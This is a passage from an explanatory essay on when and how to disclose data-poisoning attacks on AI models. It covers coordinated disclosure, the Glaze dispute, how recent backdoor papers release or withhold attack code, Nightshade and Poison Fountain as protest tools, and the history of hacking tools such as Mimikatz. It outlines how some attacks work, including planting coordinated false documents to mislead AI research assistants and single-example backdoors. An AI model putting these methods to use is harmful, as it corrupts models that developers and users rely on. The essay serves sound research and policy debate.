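The study did inspire some attackers. According to Red Hot Cyber, Poison Fountain's supporters took the results as confirmation that AI systems are easy to subvert. Anthropic had identified this risk, so the question is how much it should count against publishing.

The organisers might well have gone ahead without the study, since they object to machine intelligence itself. Futurism quotes one as saying that the technology has spread too widely for anyone to stop, so "what's left is weapons". If some of them work for major AI companies, as the reports say, they probably knew about data poisoning already. Nightshade had also made the public familiar with the idea of sabotage through training data. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, these people are above the Goldilocks zone, so publication makes little difference to what they can do.

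Poison Fountain's operators also don't visibly use any technique from the study, and nobody has shown that their samples make a model worse. In the break-even example, this would mean more attackers but no rise in their success rate, and perhaps no successes so far. On present evidence, Poison Fountain is a real but small downside of publishing the study. The downside would be larger if someone showed that the samples damage models.

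Still, the episode weakens the idea that publishing only a finding keeps the number of attackers low. Souly and colleagues withheld their code, but five people who had read the result built a service that any website owner can join. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned that publishing without practical tools often leads other people to make them. Researchers estimating how many attackers a finding will attract should therefore include those who will use the tools it inspires.

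Developers have also gained something from the service. Zhang and colleagues used its output to show that the filters behind StarCoder2 remove little of this kind of poison. A developer with similar filters now has a specific weakness to fix and can test the fix on the service's public output.

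## When should a poisoning attack be disclosed, and how much should be released?

Researchers who find a new poisoning attack have to decide whom to warn, when to publish, and how much of the attack to release. Computer security has an established routine for the timing, but it depends on someone being able to fix the flaw, which is often only partly possible with poisoning. No comparable routine exists for deciding how much to release. Some teams publish everything, and others withhold the parts they consider dangerous, though attackers can often rebuild those parts.

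### Warning the people who can fix it

The standard practice is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The two sides usually agree on a date to make it public, which allows time for a fix. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, recommend 60 to 90 days' notice for flaws in language models. If nobody maintains the software any more, the finder can go to a computer emergency response team, which handles such warnings without publicising them.

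The delay matters because attackers often act on news of a flaw faster than defenders, who have other work to do. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers began using more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure.

Language models don't fit this routine well, because removing a flaw that comes from training may mean retraining the model, which can be prohibitively expensive. An attack may also work on dozens of models from different developers, and contacting each developer takes time. Lent and colleagues still favour notifying developers, because a developer who can't fix a flaw can at least warn users or decide whether to accept the risk.

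### Carlini's argument about patching

Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, argues that the timing of disclosure should depend on whether anyone can patch the flaw. He places website flaws at one extreme, because once the owner repairs the server, every visitor is safe without having to update anything. He found about a hundred such flaws in the early 2010s and reported them all privately. Publishing them before the repair would have helped only attackers.

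A broken cipher is at the other extreme. If someone worked out how to read files encrypted with AES, a cipher used worldwide, its designers could replace it. But anyone who had saved copies of the old encrypted files could still read them, and delaying publication wouldn't prevent that. During the delay, people unaware of the attack would also keep encrypting secrets with AES. Carlini would therefore publish immediately, perhaps after a quick warning to the most prominent targets.

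He goes too far in saying that nearly all the damage has been done by this point. The old files are vulnerable, but people who saved copies can't read them until they learn the method, and publishing it makes it available to everyone. The case for publishing at once therefore also depends on how soon others would find the method and how many people would stop using the cipher once they knew about the attack. Rediscovery can be quick. When Carlini and his co-authors published a way to steal part of a commercial language model, another team that had found the attack independently published it a week later.

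One of his own cases shows that it matters whether users can protect themselves once they know about a flaw, as well as whether the flaw can be patched. As a student at Berkeley, he found that he could change other students' enrolment, or even withdraw them from the university, if they visited a web page he controlled. Everyone who had built the system had left, and nobody could fix it. He kept quiet for four years because the students had to use the system and a warning wouldn't have protected them.

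Poisoned datasets are between the two extremes. Their maintainers could add integrity checks, so Carlini and colleagues warned them before publishing the expired-domain study. They also told researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and those researchers acknowledged the flaw in Wikipedia's published copies. The team then published the study because no single maintainer could fix poisoning in general, and people building new datasets needed to know about it.

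This patch reached only some of the people at risk. Two older face datasets already came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset checked them. New hashes also can't repair a model already trained on bad images. Private notice protects future downloaders, but the maintainers may not know who already has a copy, so only publication can reach those people.

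### The dispute over Glaze

Carlini treats protected art like the broken cipher, because a better version of Glaze can't change the copies that people have already saved. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), including Carlini, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They found that forgers could already remove the protection with existing methods.

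The researchers took 18 pictures by each of ten artists, protected them with each tool, and tried four methods of removing the protection. They fine-tuned an image generator on the results and had it imitate each artist. Paid online workers then compared these imitations with others based on the artist's unprotected work. If a tool gave no protection, the workers would prefer each kind of imitation about half the time. With Noisy Upscaling, the most effective single method, the workers preferred the imitations from protected art more than 40% of the time for the typical artist, regardless of the tool.

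Glaze also did poorly when the researchers didn't try to remove it. With a standard fine-tuning program, the workers preferred the imitations from protected art 30% of the time, while Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. The workers weren't artists, who might have noticed more differences. Hönig and colleagues approached artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that exposed the tools' weaknesses.

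The researchers concluded that the tools give artists a false sense of security. An artist who trusts Glaze may post work they would otherwise have kept offline, and end up worse off than without it. The researchers also noted that their best methods used only software available before the tools came out, so even unskilled forgers could have beaten the protection from the start. If so, publishing gave forgers little they couldn't already have found, which makes the case for early publication stronger than for a newly invented attack.

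Carlini says the team sent Glaze's makers a draft to check for errors, but saw no reason to wait for a patch. During any delay, artists might post more work that the tool couldn't protect.

In a note on Glaze's website, its makers thanked the researchers for testing it rigorously and telling them before publication. They confirmed that the attack did significant damage to version 1 of the protection and some to version 2.0. They added that the attack often spoils the picture too, especially faces and heavily textured art, because it replaces much of the original detail with model-generated detail. They also announced version 2.1, which is more resistant to Noisy Upscaling.

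Their main disagreement was over whether imperfect protection is worth having. The makers wrote that people benefit from antivirus programs, firewalls and spam filters even though all of them fail sometimes. Artists suffer harm every day, so a tool can help them even if someone breaks it later. The makers think most artists understand that this is a continuing struggle and will protect their pictures again when a new version comes out.

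The comparison with spam filters holds for casual imitators, since someone who doesn't bother to remove the protection will often get a worse imitation, just as a filter stops careless spammers. The comparison holds less well over time, because a spam filter's maker can update it before the next message arrives, but protecting a picture again does nothing about the copies imitators have already saved.

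The researchers' case has a gap too, because they didn't measure how Glaze changes what artists post. An artist who would have posted the same pictures without Glaze loses only a little image quality by using it, and gains whatever protection it offers. But false confidence in Glaze could harm an artist who would otherwise have kept their best work private. Asking Glaze users which pictures they would have withheld without it would give some idea of how common such artists are.

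The two sides disagreed less about timing than the surrounding argument suggests. Carlini wrote his essay in reply to messages on a public chat server. By his account, Ben Zhao, the Chicago professor whose group makes Glaze, doubted in those messages that Carlini cared about improving security. The official note is much friendlier and contains no objection to the publication date.

The two teams also helped each other by sharing code privately. Glaze's makers first tested a version of Noisy Upscaling that they had written from the description by Hönig and colleagues. When the researchers sent them the original code, it produced better pictures, and the makers updated their note to say so. Glaze's makers shared the fine-tuning program from their original evaluation, which helped explain why the two teams' results differed so much. They could not share the code for Glaze itself, so Hönig and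 colleagues had to test the version that artists download.

### What researchers report doing

Few papers describe any such exchange. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language software. They searched the field's main archive for work on inputs designed to fool a model, backdoors, and methods of recovering private data. They checked by hand whether each paper discussed ethics or misuse, reported coordinated disclosure, and linked to working code.

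Of the 80 papers, 41 didn't discuss ethics at all, and only 37% mentioned misuse. None reported coordinated disclosure. Readers couldn't get the code for 36% of the papers because the paper offered none, the link was broken, or the link led to an empty page.

The absence of coordinated disclosure probably makes researchers look more careless than they are. In many of the papers, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves or models that were no longer state of the art. Others may have warned a company without reporting it. But papers on attacks against newer commercial models, such as OpenAI's, also don't mention whether the researchers warned anyone.

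Some teams think coordinated disclosure doesn't apply to their work. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) shows how an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model for programmers with fewer poisoned examples. It says such disclosure is irrelevant because the researchers found no flaw in a specific product. This is reasonable for a general weakness in how models learn, since no single company could remove it. Lent and colleagues would still ask researchers to try to alert the providers of any open models they attack, which takes little more than an email or a post on the model's hosting page.

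Happe and Cito's *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) audits research in a neighbouring field, AI agents that break into computer systems on their own. The current version covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 57% acknowledged that people could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete step to protect the public, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. By contrast, 91% described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent on an isolated network.

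Nine of the papers described attacks that got around an AI model's safety restrictions, and none reported that the researchers had told the model's developer. The flaws these attacks exploit may be among the easiest to patch, because a company that runs a model as an online service can often change its safeguards without retraining it. By Carlini's reasoning, researchers should report such flaws privately before publishing.

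In their survey, Lent and colleagues count missing code as a failure, because attackers will find time to rebuild a published attack and busy defenders often won't. Happe and Cito, in theirs, count it as a precaution if the researchers say they withheld the code for security reasons. Only four of the 54 papers Happe and Cito surveyed withheld or restricted code for that reason. Another 21 published it, six printed attack prompts without the full code, and 23 said nothing about it. Most missing code may therefore be due more to habit or lack of time than to caution.

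Conferences have begun to ask more of researchers. Happe and Cito list six security conferences that reserved the right in 2026 to reject papers on ethical grounds. One of them, USENIX Security, requires researchers to describe how they have reduced the potential harm or to list the risks that remain. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will change much, because researchers can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without reducing it.

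Researchers don't necessarily have to publish attack code to get a paper accepted. The guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, bar reviewers from rejecting a paper simply for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a backdoor paper, reproduces these guidelines, and its own code is fully public.

### What each way of releasing an attack achieves

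Practice varies widely among recent papers. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can put a backdoor into some simple models. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) shows that a short phrase in the input can wipe out much of the running summary these models keep of what they read. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants documents to mislead AI research assistants, which search the web and write long reports. *Lethe* (2025) presents a method for removing backdoors, which its developers tested on models they had poisoned.

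The attacks on running summaries and research assistants aren't data poisoning in the strict sense, but the researchers faced the same choice about what to release.

| Work | What the researchers share | What they withhold or restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Peinemann and colleagues | All code and data | Nothing |
| Le Mercier and colleagues | All code and data, described as for defensive research | Nothing |
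| Pan and colleagues | Evaluation code, a defence, simplified prompt templates | Attack documents and the scripts that construct them |
| *Lethe* | Code for the defence, instructions for repeating the attacks | Triggers and poisoned models |
| Wu and colleagues | Code, once the paper is accepted | Access only for researchers they approve |

Peinemann and colleagues released their attack in full, including the code, judging that the benefits outweighed the risk of misuse. That seems right for this attack, because anyone who can follow the paper's formulas could write the program. The poisoned example is a point far from the honest data in a random direction. When data has many measurements, a random direction is nearly at right angles to most honest examples, so they hardly counteract the poison. The researchers also didn't test whether a filter would detect such an extreme example, so it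 isn't clear how useful the attack would be in practice.

Le Mercier and colleagues say their material has "intended use restricted to defensive research", but they released the code under the MIT licence and the test questions under CC-BY-4.0. These licences allow almost any use by people who keep the notice or give credit, so the restriction is only a request. *BackdoorLLM* similarly says that its benchmark is only for academic research and developing safe AI, but makes all its code and data public.

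Such statements don't hinder other researchers, and they may remind a well-meaning user to get permission before testing someone else's system. Neither these statements nor a stricter licence would stop a person who intends to break the law.

Le Mercier and colleagues have a better argument for openness, which is that determined attackers could find the weakness anyway while developers remained unaware of it. Their later detector for these attacks scored 99.3% on a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. This shows that studying the attack helped defenders, but not that the public release did, since the team already had its own code.

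**Withholding poisoned models.** *Lethe* withholds its poisoned models to avoid helping attackers, but it explains how to repeat the attacks on models that anyone can download. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), which tests backdoors in chatbots for psychological counselling, also withholds its poisoned models but shares the code, prompts and settings, along with harmless examples that let readers check its claims.

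An attacker who can fine-tune a model could use this material to make a poisoned one. Withholding the finished model mainly stops people who can't fine-tune, and it prevents accidents, such as someone downloading and using the model without knowing about the backdoor. It hinders researchers moderately, because they can train a similar model but can't test a detector on exactly the same one.

Pan and colleagues withheld the false documents used in their attack, the scripts that construct them and any tools for getting them into live search results. They had written five documents for each of 25 research questions, designed so that each supports the next and together they look like independent evidence. When all five were planted among real search results, 26.4% of the claims in the AI assistant's reports, weighted by influence, repeated the false story.

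Even without the scripts, an attacker can learn a lot from the paper. A person chooses the false story and the steps of the argument, a language model drafts the documents, and a person checks them. Someone with a chatbot and some skill at writing could do the same, so withholding the scripts mostly slows down people who want a finished tool.

Withholding the attack scripts hinders defenders more than attackers. Pan and colleagues report that their defence reduced the share of contaminated claims from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten of the questions. A team testing a rival defence would have to write its own false documents, so the two results wouldn't be comparable. The paper's summary also says that code is available, but readers learn only from the ethics section that the attack scripts are missing.

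**Gated release** would let the rival team use the original documents without giving them to everyone. Wu and colleagues plan to put their code on Zenodo, an online research archive, and review each request for access. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), which studies how poisoned datasets could mislead AI systems that do scientific research, protects its data with a password available from the researchers on request. LightShed's makers also share their code only on request.

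Gating suits the attack that Wu and colleagues designed, since ready-made code is most useful to attackers who supply the dataset themselves. But it requires the researchers to judge strangers' motives and answer requests for years. They may turn away a capable student or independent researcher who isn't backed by a well-known institution. And if one approved person leaks the code, nobody can take it back.

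Withholding or gating part of an attack also achieves less if outsiders can rebuild that part quickly. Researchers could test this before publishing by giving a coding agent the draft paper on an isolated computer and timing how long it takes to produce a working attack. If the agent succeeds within an afternoon, withholding the scripts gains very little time and still leaves other defenders without a common test. If it fails after several days of expert help, the case for gating is much stronger.

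## Is it right to release a poisoning tool for self-defence or protest?

The makers of Nightshade and Poison Fountain released their software for use on other people's models, so they can't defend it as only for research. Supporters instead justify such tools as a way to deter companies from using people's work without consent, to protest, or to sabotage a technology they consider dangerous. The strength of each justification depends on who gets hurt, whether a developer can avoid the damage by respecting people's refusal to have their work used, whether the poisoners act openly, and whether someone could use the tool against an innocent person. By these tests, there is a reasonable case for Nightshade but a poor one for Poison Fountain.

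### Tools that affect only the wrongdoer

Even the Australian Federal Police have taken up data poisoning as self-defence. *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes Silverer, a tool they are developing with the university. It subtly alters pictures to make it harder for criminals to turn them into deepfakes or child abuse material. Glaze does something similar against people who imitate an artist's style.

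These tools are easy to justify. Glaze spoils only the copy of a model fine-tuned on the protected pictures, so a developer who leaves those pictures alone is unaffected. Using it against an innocent artist would achieve little, since it would only make their work harder to imitate. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian group that studies automated decision-making, compares data poisoning with older tricks such as wearing make-up or costumes to defeat facial recognition. The comparison fits Glaze well, because a disguise protects the wearer without damaging the system for anyone else.

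### Nightshade as a deterrent

Nightshade is harder to justify, because it is designed to damage the original model for everyone who uses it. In a statement in VentureBeat's *Nightshade, the free tool that poisons AI models, is now available*, its makers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that companies will consider paying artists instead, and that they don't want to break models. In the University of Chicago podcast *Fighting back against AI piracy, with Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng*, Zhao says the aim is to give copyright "a little bit of teeth". Shawn Shan, the Nightshade paper's lead author, told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, that companies can take artists' work because they have so much more power.

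The idea of using data to bargain with technology companies predates Nightshade. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) reports a proposal by Northwestern University researchers to treat the public's data as a collective bargaining chip, with poisoning as one tactic. Bargaining works only if the other side gains something by agreeing. Nightshade allows for this because an artist can supply clean pictures to a company that pays.

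Whether the deterrent is strong enough depends on the costs of licensing and cleaning. In an invented example, a licence costs $1 per picture, and finding and cleaning poisoned pictures costs one cent per picture checked. A company that wants 100 million pictures can pay $100 million for licences or $1 million for cleaning. If a million of the pictures are poisoned, a detector as good as LightShed would miss about 200, probably spread over many different words. Nightshade makes scraping more expensive in this example, but still far cheaper than licensing. The deterrent is much stronger against a company that doesn't clean its data, or that would rather discard the pictures than risk a lawsuit.

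A developer can avoid most, but not all, of the damage by leaving out the work of artists who object. Fans repost pictures on other websites, where the artist's refusal may not appear, and many developers start from lists of links that someone else compiled. Even a careful developer could therefore collect poisoned pictures by accident.

Artists could reduce this risk by stating next to each picture that they have used Nightshade. A label would help a dishonest company find the pictures it needs to clean, but LightShed can already find nearly all of them. So artists who want to stay out of the training data would lose very little, and honest developers would know which pictures to skip.

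People other than artists can also use the tool. VentureBeat notes that nothing technical prevents someone from using Nightshade on pictures they didn't make. The Nightshade paper suggests that a company could make a model draw Tesla cars whenever someone asks for a luxury car, or that Disney could have its characters replaced with generic ones. When Keegan asked about such uses, Shan compared them to the misuse of copy-protection technology. He accepted that there might be some collateral damage but thought it worthwhile to give artists a way to fight back. He added that small and medium-sized game companies also worry about AI taking their work.

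That answer is more convincing for Disney than for Tesla. A studio that protects its own characters is doing what artists do, but a carmaker that corrupts the meaning of "luxury car" protects nothing of its own and harms its competitors and the people who ask a model for pictures. Because the phrase is so common, the carmaker would need to get a great many pictures into the training data to change its meaning, and a company with that much influence over the web might find it easier to advertise.

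More fundamentally, people disagree about whether training without consent wrongs the artist at all. AI companies say it is fair use under US law. Even if they are right, artists don't obviously owe anyone useful training data, and a Nightshade picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people who visit the artist's page. But if the companies are right, the developer has done nothing wrong either, so the artist would need a better reason to damage its model than the copying of a picture.

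### Is Nightshade a form of hacking?

VentureBeat reports that when Nightshade came out, some people online said it amounted to a cyberattack. Whatever a court would decide, using Nightshade is morally different from hacking into someone else's computer, because artists change their own pictures, which reach the model only because a company copied them.

Zhao, who led the work by Shan and colleagues, has compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch because someone keeps stealing it. The comparison explains why many people sympathise with the artists, but it leaves out the model's users. Hot sauce burns only the thief, whereas a company that trains on stolen pictures sells the results to customers, who may not know where the pictures came from. The company is largely to blame for the effect on these customers, since it chose to take the pictures, but the artist also knew that they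 would be affected.

The hacking charge is weaker still because the developers were open about the tool. Shan and colleagues published their method under their own names in October 2023, about three months before they released the app. Zhao told VentureBeat in January 2024 that his team hadn't heard from the companies and didn't expect to.

### Poisoning as civil disobedience

Three researchers at Monash University defend poisoning as a form of protest in *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), which Stuff republished from the website The Conversation. They argue that if AI companies, with the state's approval, violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or safe work, poisoning their data may be ethical even where it is illegal. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

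Rawls's definition of civil disobedience is too narrow to support this argument. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes civil disobedience as public, non-violent and carried out by people who accept the legal consequences. He saw it as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, which a protester can't make in secret, so hidden poisoning doesn't qualify. His definition also requires breaking the law, so an artist who uses Nightshade may not qualify either. If altering your own picture is legal, doing so is ordinary protest and needs no special justification.

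Some philosophers think Rawls was too strict. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that secret or evasive lawbreaking can also be right when the injustice is serious. People who hid escaped slaves had to keep it secret, but they weren't exposing strangers to a danger the strangers needed to know about. Users of a poisoned model might need a warning, and the poisoner can't give one without also alerting the developer.

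The historical examples in Stuff show how much the method of protest matters. Rosa Parks openly refused to give up her seat on a full bus, and the boycott that followed hurt the bus company because passengers stopped paying fares. The Monash researchers also mention hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes, which hurt the hotel by spoiling things for guests who had done nothing wrong. Data poisoning is more like the salt than the boycott, because it hurts the company by harming its customers.

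They also list editing Wikipedia as a way to poison data without special skills. This is one of the least defensible methods, because false edits immediately mislead people and make work for volunteer editors, whether or not an AI company ever trains on them. Jokes on Reddit do less harm, as long as readers can tell they are jokes.

The researchers acknowledge that people's excessive trust in AI systems is a serious problem for their argument. If users keep believing a model after its answers get worse, poisoning could add to the harm the protesters object to.

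Protesters could meet most of these objections by poisoning openly. A group of website owners could give their names, announce that certain pages contain false material, instruct crawlers to avoid those pages, and say what a company would have to do for the poisoning to stop. Developers could easily filter out this poison, so it would probably do little damage to a model. It might still work as a protest, which needs people to notice it and understand the demand.

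### Poison Fountain and the argument from danger

Poison Fountain's organisers have a more radical aim, since they see machine intelligence itself as the threat. Futurism reports that they don't think regulation alone can deal with it. If they are right, averting the threat would justify damaging some software. But their argument depends on whether faulty code would make the world safer.

One commenter in atomic128's Hacker News thread argued that every period in which AI gets worse leaves more time for real action against it. But the companies closest to building dangerous systems also have the most money and staff for cleaning data, so the poison is more likely to end up in the models of universities, volunteers and small firms. That would slow the developers who pose the least danger and increase the lead of the largest companies. A model trained on subtly wrong code isn't clearly safer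 either, since it could remain almost as capable while putting more errors into the software it writes.

The commenters also disagreed about whether a developer could avoid the poison by behaving well. One thought it was meant to work like copy protection, affecting only developers who take data without paying for it. Another disagreed, saying the project's website presents AI simply as a threat. The organisers' statement supports the second commenter, since it gives no conditions under which they would stop.

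Website owners can use the service more fairly than its organisers intend. The plugin for Discourse forums tells crawlers by default to avoid the poisoned pages, which makes it closer to deterrence. However, it doesn't protect developers who later train on data that a less careful crawler collected.

The organisers state their purpose publicly but hide their names. According to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which quotes The Register's report, the source asked for anonymity mainly because of a job at a major US technology company. This is understandable, since they would probably be fired. But anonymity also prevents the public from checking whether any of the organisers would gain from damage to a competitor, and it leaves users harmed by the poison with nobody to hold responsible.

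Unlike a Nightshade picture, Poison Fountain's output could mislead people as well as models. A programmer who found one of its samples and copied the code would get the wrong answer. This is less likely because the links are hard for people to see, but a crawler could pass the code to a search engine or public archive where people would find it.

### Harm to users and small developers

The severity of the collateral harm depends on what the model produces. Someone who asks for a picture of a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake and try again, but a mistake in a program can stay hidden until the program fails. Faulty code is therefore a more dangerous poison than misleading pictures.

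TechRadar warns of worse possibilities, such as a medical assistant that gives bad advice about one condition or banking software with a hidden security flaw. It argues that hospitals, banks and government agencies often use models trained on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. This is a good reason to worry about targeted attacks on those institutions, but it applies less to Nightshade and Poison Fountain, because a model trained on a hospital's own records wouldn't learn from crawled web pages. The danger is greater if the hospital starts from a general model that was trained on such pages.

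Small developers may suffer more than large ones because they may lack the software and staff to clean their data. Shan and colleagues argue that small AI companies have no incentive to respect opt-outs. That is a reason not to exempt every small company, but it doesn't justify harming those that respect artists' wishes. Labels on poisoned pictures would help these companies most.

Some of the burden could also fall on people who have no say in what a company collects. Hao (2023) asks whether poisoning might simply create more work for content moderators and the people who clean and label training data. If a company responds to Nightshade by hiring more people to check pictures, the artists have raised its costs as they intended, but none of the extra money goes to artists.

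### What if the poison doesn't work?

A tool that fails to damage models does little harm to the models' users but is also a weak deterrent. Artists still spend time applying it and accept some visible marks on their work. Scientific American describes an artist, Zakuga, who has found some peace of mind in tools like Glaze and Nightshade, though experts warn that these tools won't protect artists' livelihoods in the long term.

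The Chicago team, which calls itself the Glaze Project, acknowledges on its website that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could expose art it now protects. The team argues that courts and regulators may take years to act, and artists need something in the meantime. This is a fair reason to offer a stopgap, provided that artists know it is temporary and someone keeps it up to date.

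The team updated Glaze after the attack by Hönig and colleagues, but there is less evidence that it has kept Nightshade up to date. The newest version listed on the Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page is from April 2024 and fixes a fault on Mac computers. LightShed appeared the following year, so an artist who downloads that version is using a kind of perturbation that software can already detect and remove.

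People want such a tool. Zhao told VentureBeat that Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. That demand could put some pressure on companies even if the poison is weak, because a company that hasn't tested its effect may not want to risk training on poisoned pictures. But the download count doesn't show how many people posted poisoned pictures, or whether any company changed what it collects.

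### Is Nightshade's code public?

In January 2024 Zhao said his team would probably release an open-source version of Nightshade "at some point", and Shan and colleagues have since put research code on GitHub. They describe it as a basic implementation for experiments and direct artists to the app instead. The app is free, but its licence forbids users from modifying the code. Glaze isn't open source at all, which the Glaze Project says is to "raise the bar for adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed around how the tool works.

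This reason is weaker than it sounds, because LightShed's developers learned to remove the protection by running the tools, without access to their code. Keeping the code secret also made it harder for Hönig and colleagues to test Glaze, though they still found serious weaknesses. Artists have to decide how much to rely on these tools, so they benefit more from independent tests than from secrecy that determined opponents can get around.

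Nightshade's public code allows such tests, but the results may not apply exactly to the app released for artists. The research version measures the size of its changes differently, which makes the poison more stable but easier to see. It also lets the user choose which false idea to attach to a word, while the app chooses automatically. Researchers need that choice to run controlled experiments, but it would also help a company that wanted a model to draw its own products. In this respect, the research version is easier to misuse than the app.

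## What happened when hacking tools were published, and does the lesson carry over?

People in computer security have argued since the 1990s about publishing offensive security tools, which are programs that break into computers or help an intruder who is already inside. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems with these tools and report the weaknesses. Criminals use published tools on a large scale to steal and extort, and selling a tool only to approved customers has slowed them but not stopped them. This history is only a partial guide to poisoning, because many intruders could use a hacking tool as soon as they had it, while most people with a poisoning toolkit would still have no way into a developer's training data.

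### Three tools that testers and criminals share

Metasploit, which HD Moore released in 2003, is a free, open-source collection of ready-made attacks on known software flaws. A tester picks an attack, aims it at a client's server and sees whether it gets in. Spies use it too. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that Turla, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, had spent two years using Metasploit for the first stage of its intrusions. If an attempt failed, the victim found only traces of a program anyone could have used.

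Mimikatz extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows computer that its user already controls. Its French developer, Benjamin Delpy, found in 2011 that a Windows feature called WDigest exposed these passwords. According to CIO's *What is Mimikatz?*, Microsoft dismissed his report, so he put a working program online, at first without its source code. SecurityWeek reports that after he gave a talk, a man in a dark suit demanded a copy of the code on a USB drive. Delpy handed one over and immediately published the code, because he thought defenders should understand a program that criminals were likely to use against them.

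Testers use Mimikatz to show a client how far an intruder could get from a single infected computer. Attackers also used it in NotPetya and BadRabbit, two destructive attacks of 2017 that the British government blamed on Russian military intelligence. In *Mimikatz*, the non-profit Center for Internet Security describes a smaller case in which someone entered a US local government's network through a supplier. The intruder used Mimikatz to collect administrators' passwords, moved from computer to computer and copied files.

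Cobalt Strike, a commercial product dating from 2012, imitates an intruder who has already broken into a network. It installs a small program, called a beacon, on a computer in the network, and the user sends commands through the beacon. This lets a company test whether its security staff would notice a real intruder. Its owner, Fortra, checks who its customers are before selling to them.

Richard Bejtlich argues in *Security community tools help intruders* that publishing hacking tools undermines the security industry's strategy. He says the industry had spent a decade trying to make intrusions more expensive while its testers did the intruders' research for them. Supporters of publication reply that it teaches defenders what to expect, keeps testers' tools up to date and attracts newcomers to an understaffed industry. The security practitioners Mario Silic surveyed saw both benefits and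 harms.

### What Litvak found in the malware

Paul Litvak (2020), a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, pointed out in *VB2020* that there was very little evidence for either side of the debate. He tried to supply some by finding out which tools attackers use.

In *The OST map*, Litvak explains that the same source code can produce slightly different programs, so he compiled each tool with many different settings and recorded the resulting patterns of machine instructions. He then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) says the study covered 129 open-source tools. The Daily Swig's breakdown accounts for only 109 of them. Litvak matched 80 by their code and relied on security companies' reports for the other 29, which were script-based.

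Attackers of every kind used the tools, from petty criminals to government spies, but they preferred some types to others.

| Type of tool | What it does | Use by attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory injection | Runs hidden code inside another program's memory | Among the most common |
| Remote access | Controls someone else's computer from a distance | Among the most common |
| Lateral movement | Spreads from one computer to others in a network | Mostly Mimikatz |
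| Permission bypass | Gets round the Windows request for an administrator's approval | Mostly one library, with a different favourite among Asian groups |
| Credential stealing | Collects people's saved login details | Unpopular |
| Complex tools of any type | Varies | Rare, even when the tool was powerful |

Mimikatz also collects passwords, but Litvak counted it under lateral movement because intruders use the passwords to reach other computers. He thought the other password-collecting tools were unpopular because criminals could get better ones on underground forums.

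The attackers also differed in how well they understood the tools they had taken. The least skilled pasted in code without knowing how it worked and often forgot to remove text that identified its source. Most of the middle group were ordinary criminals who could adapt a tool to their own software. The most skilled, often working for governments, built the tools into their own systems or, like Turla, used them to hide who they were.

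Litvak recommended that people who publish attack tools make them more complicated to use, since attackers avoided complicated ones. This would also make the tools harder for students and small companies to use, and attackers may have had other reasons to avoid the complicated tools he looked at. He also recommended including unusual values that defenders can search for. The login tickets that Mimikatz forges, for example, last ten years by default, which no ordinary network would allow.

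Even without such help, defenders can exploit copied code. *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (Litvak, 2020) shows how to write a rule that recognises a library by its machine instructions. Attackers can easily delete identifying text, as several groups did once they noticed it, but the program needs its instructions to work. Litvak's first rule also matched harmless programs, so he added another pattern to narrow it. The Daily Swig reports that in June 2020 Intezer searched for one widely copied library and found many samples from Lazarus, a North Korean group, that almost no antivirus program had recognised.

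### What the attackers would have done otherwise

Litvak's map shows who used the tools but not how much harm publishing them caused. Suppose 100 groups use a published tool. If 60 would otherwise have bought something similar, 30 would have written their own and 10 would have given up, publication enabled 10 groups and saved the other 90 some time or money. If all 100 would have given up, publication enabled all of them, but the malware samples would look the same.

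Some findings suggest that attackers had alternatives. Criminals already had their own password stealers, which supports Tiffany Rad's argument that restrictions can hurt defenders more than criminals, who can buy tools on the black market. Other findings suggest that publication mattered. If attackers avoided tools that were merely hard to use, many of them probably couldn't have written one from scratch. Litvak thought that unskilled groups used published tools to do what they couldn't do alone, while advanced groups used them to free up staff for other work.

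The study didn't measure the benefits either, since nobody had counted the attacks that testers prevented. Litvak told The Daily Swig that he was still undecided but doubted the value of publishing remote-control frameworks, because they give an intruder nearly everything needed for the next attack.

### Does it help to sell only to approved customers?

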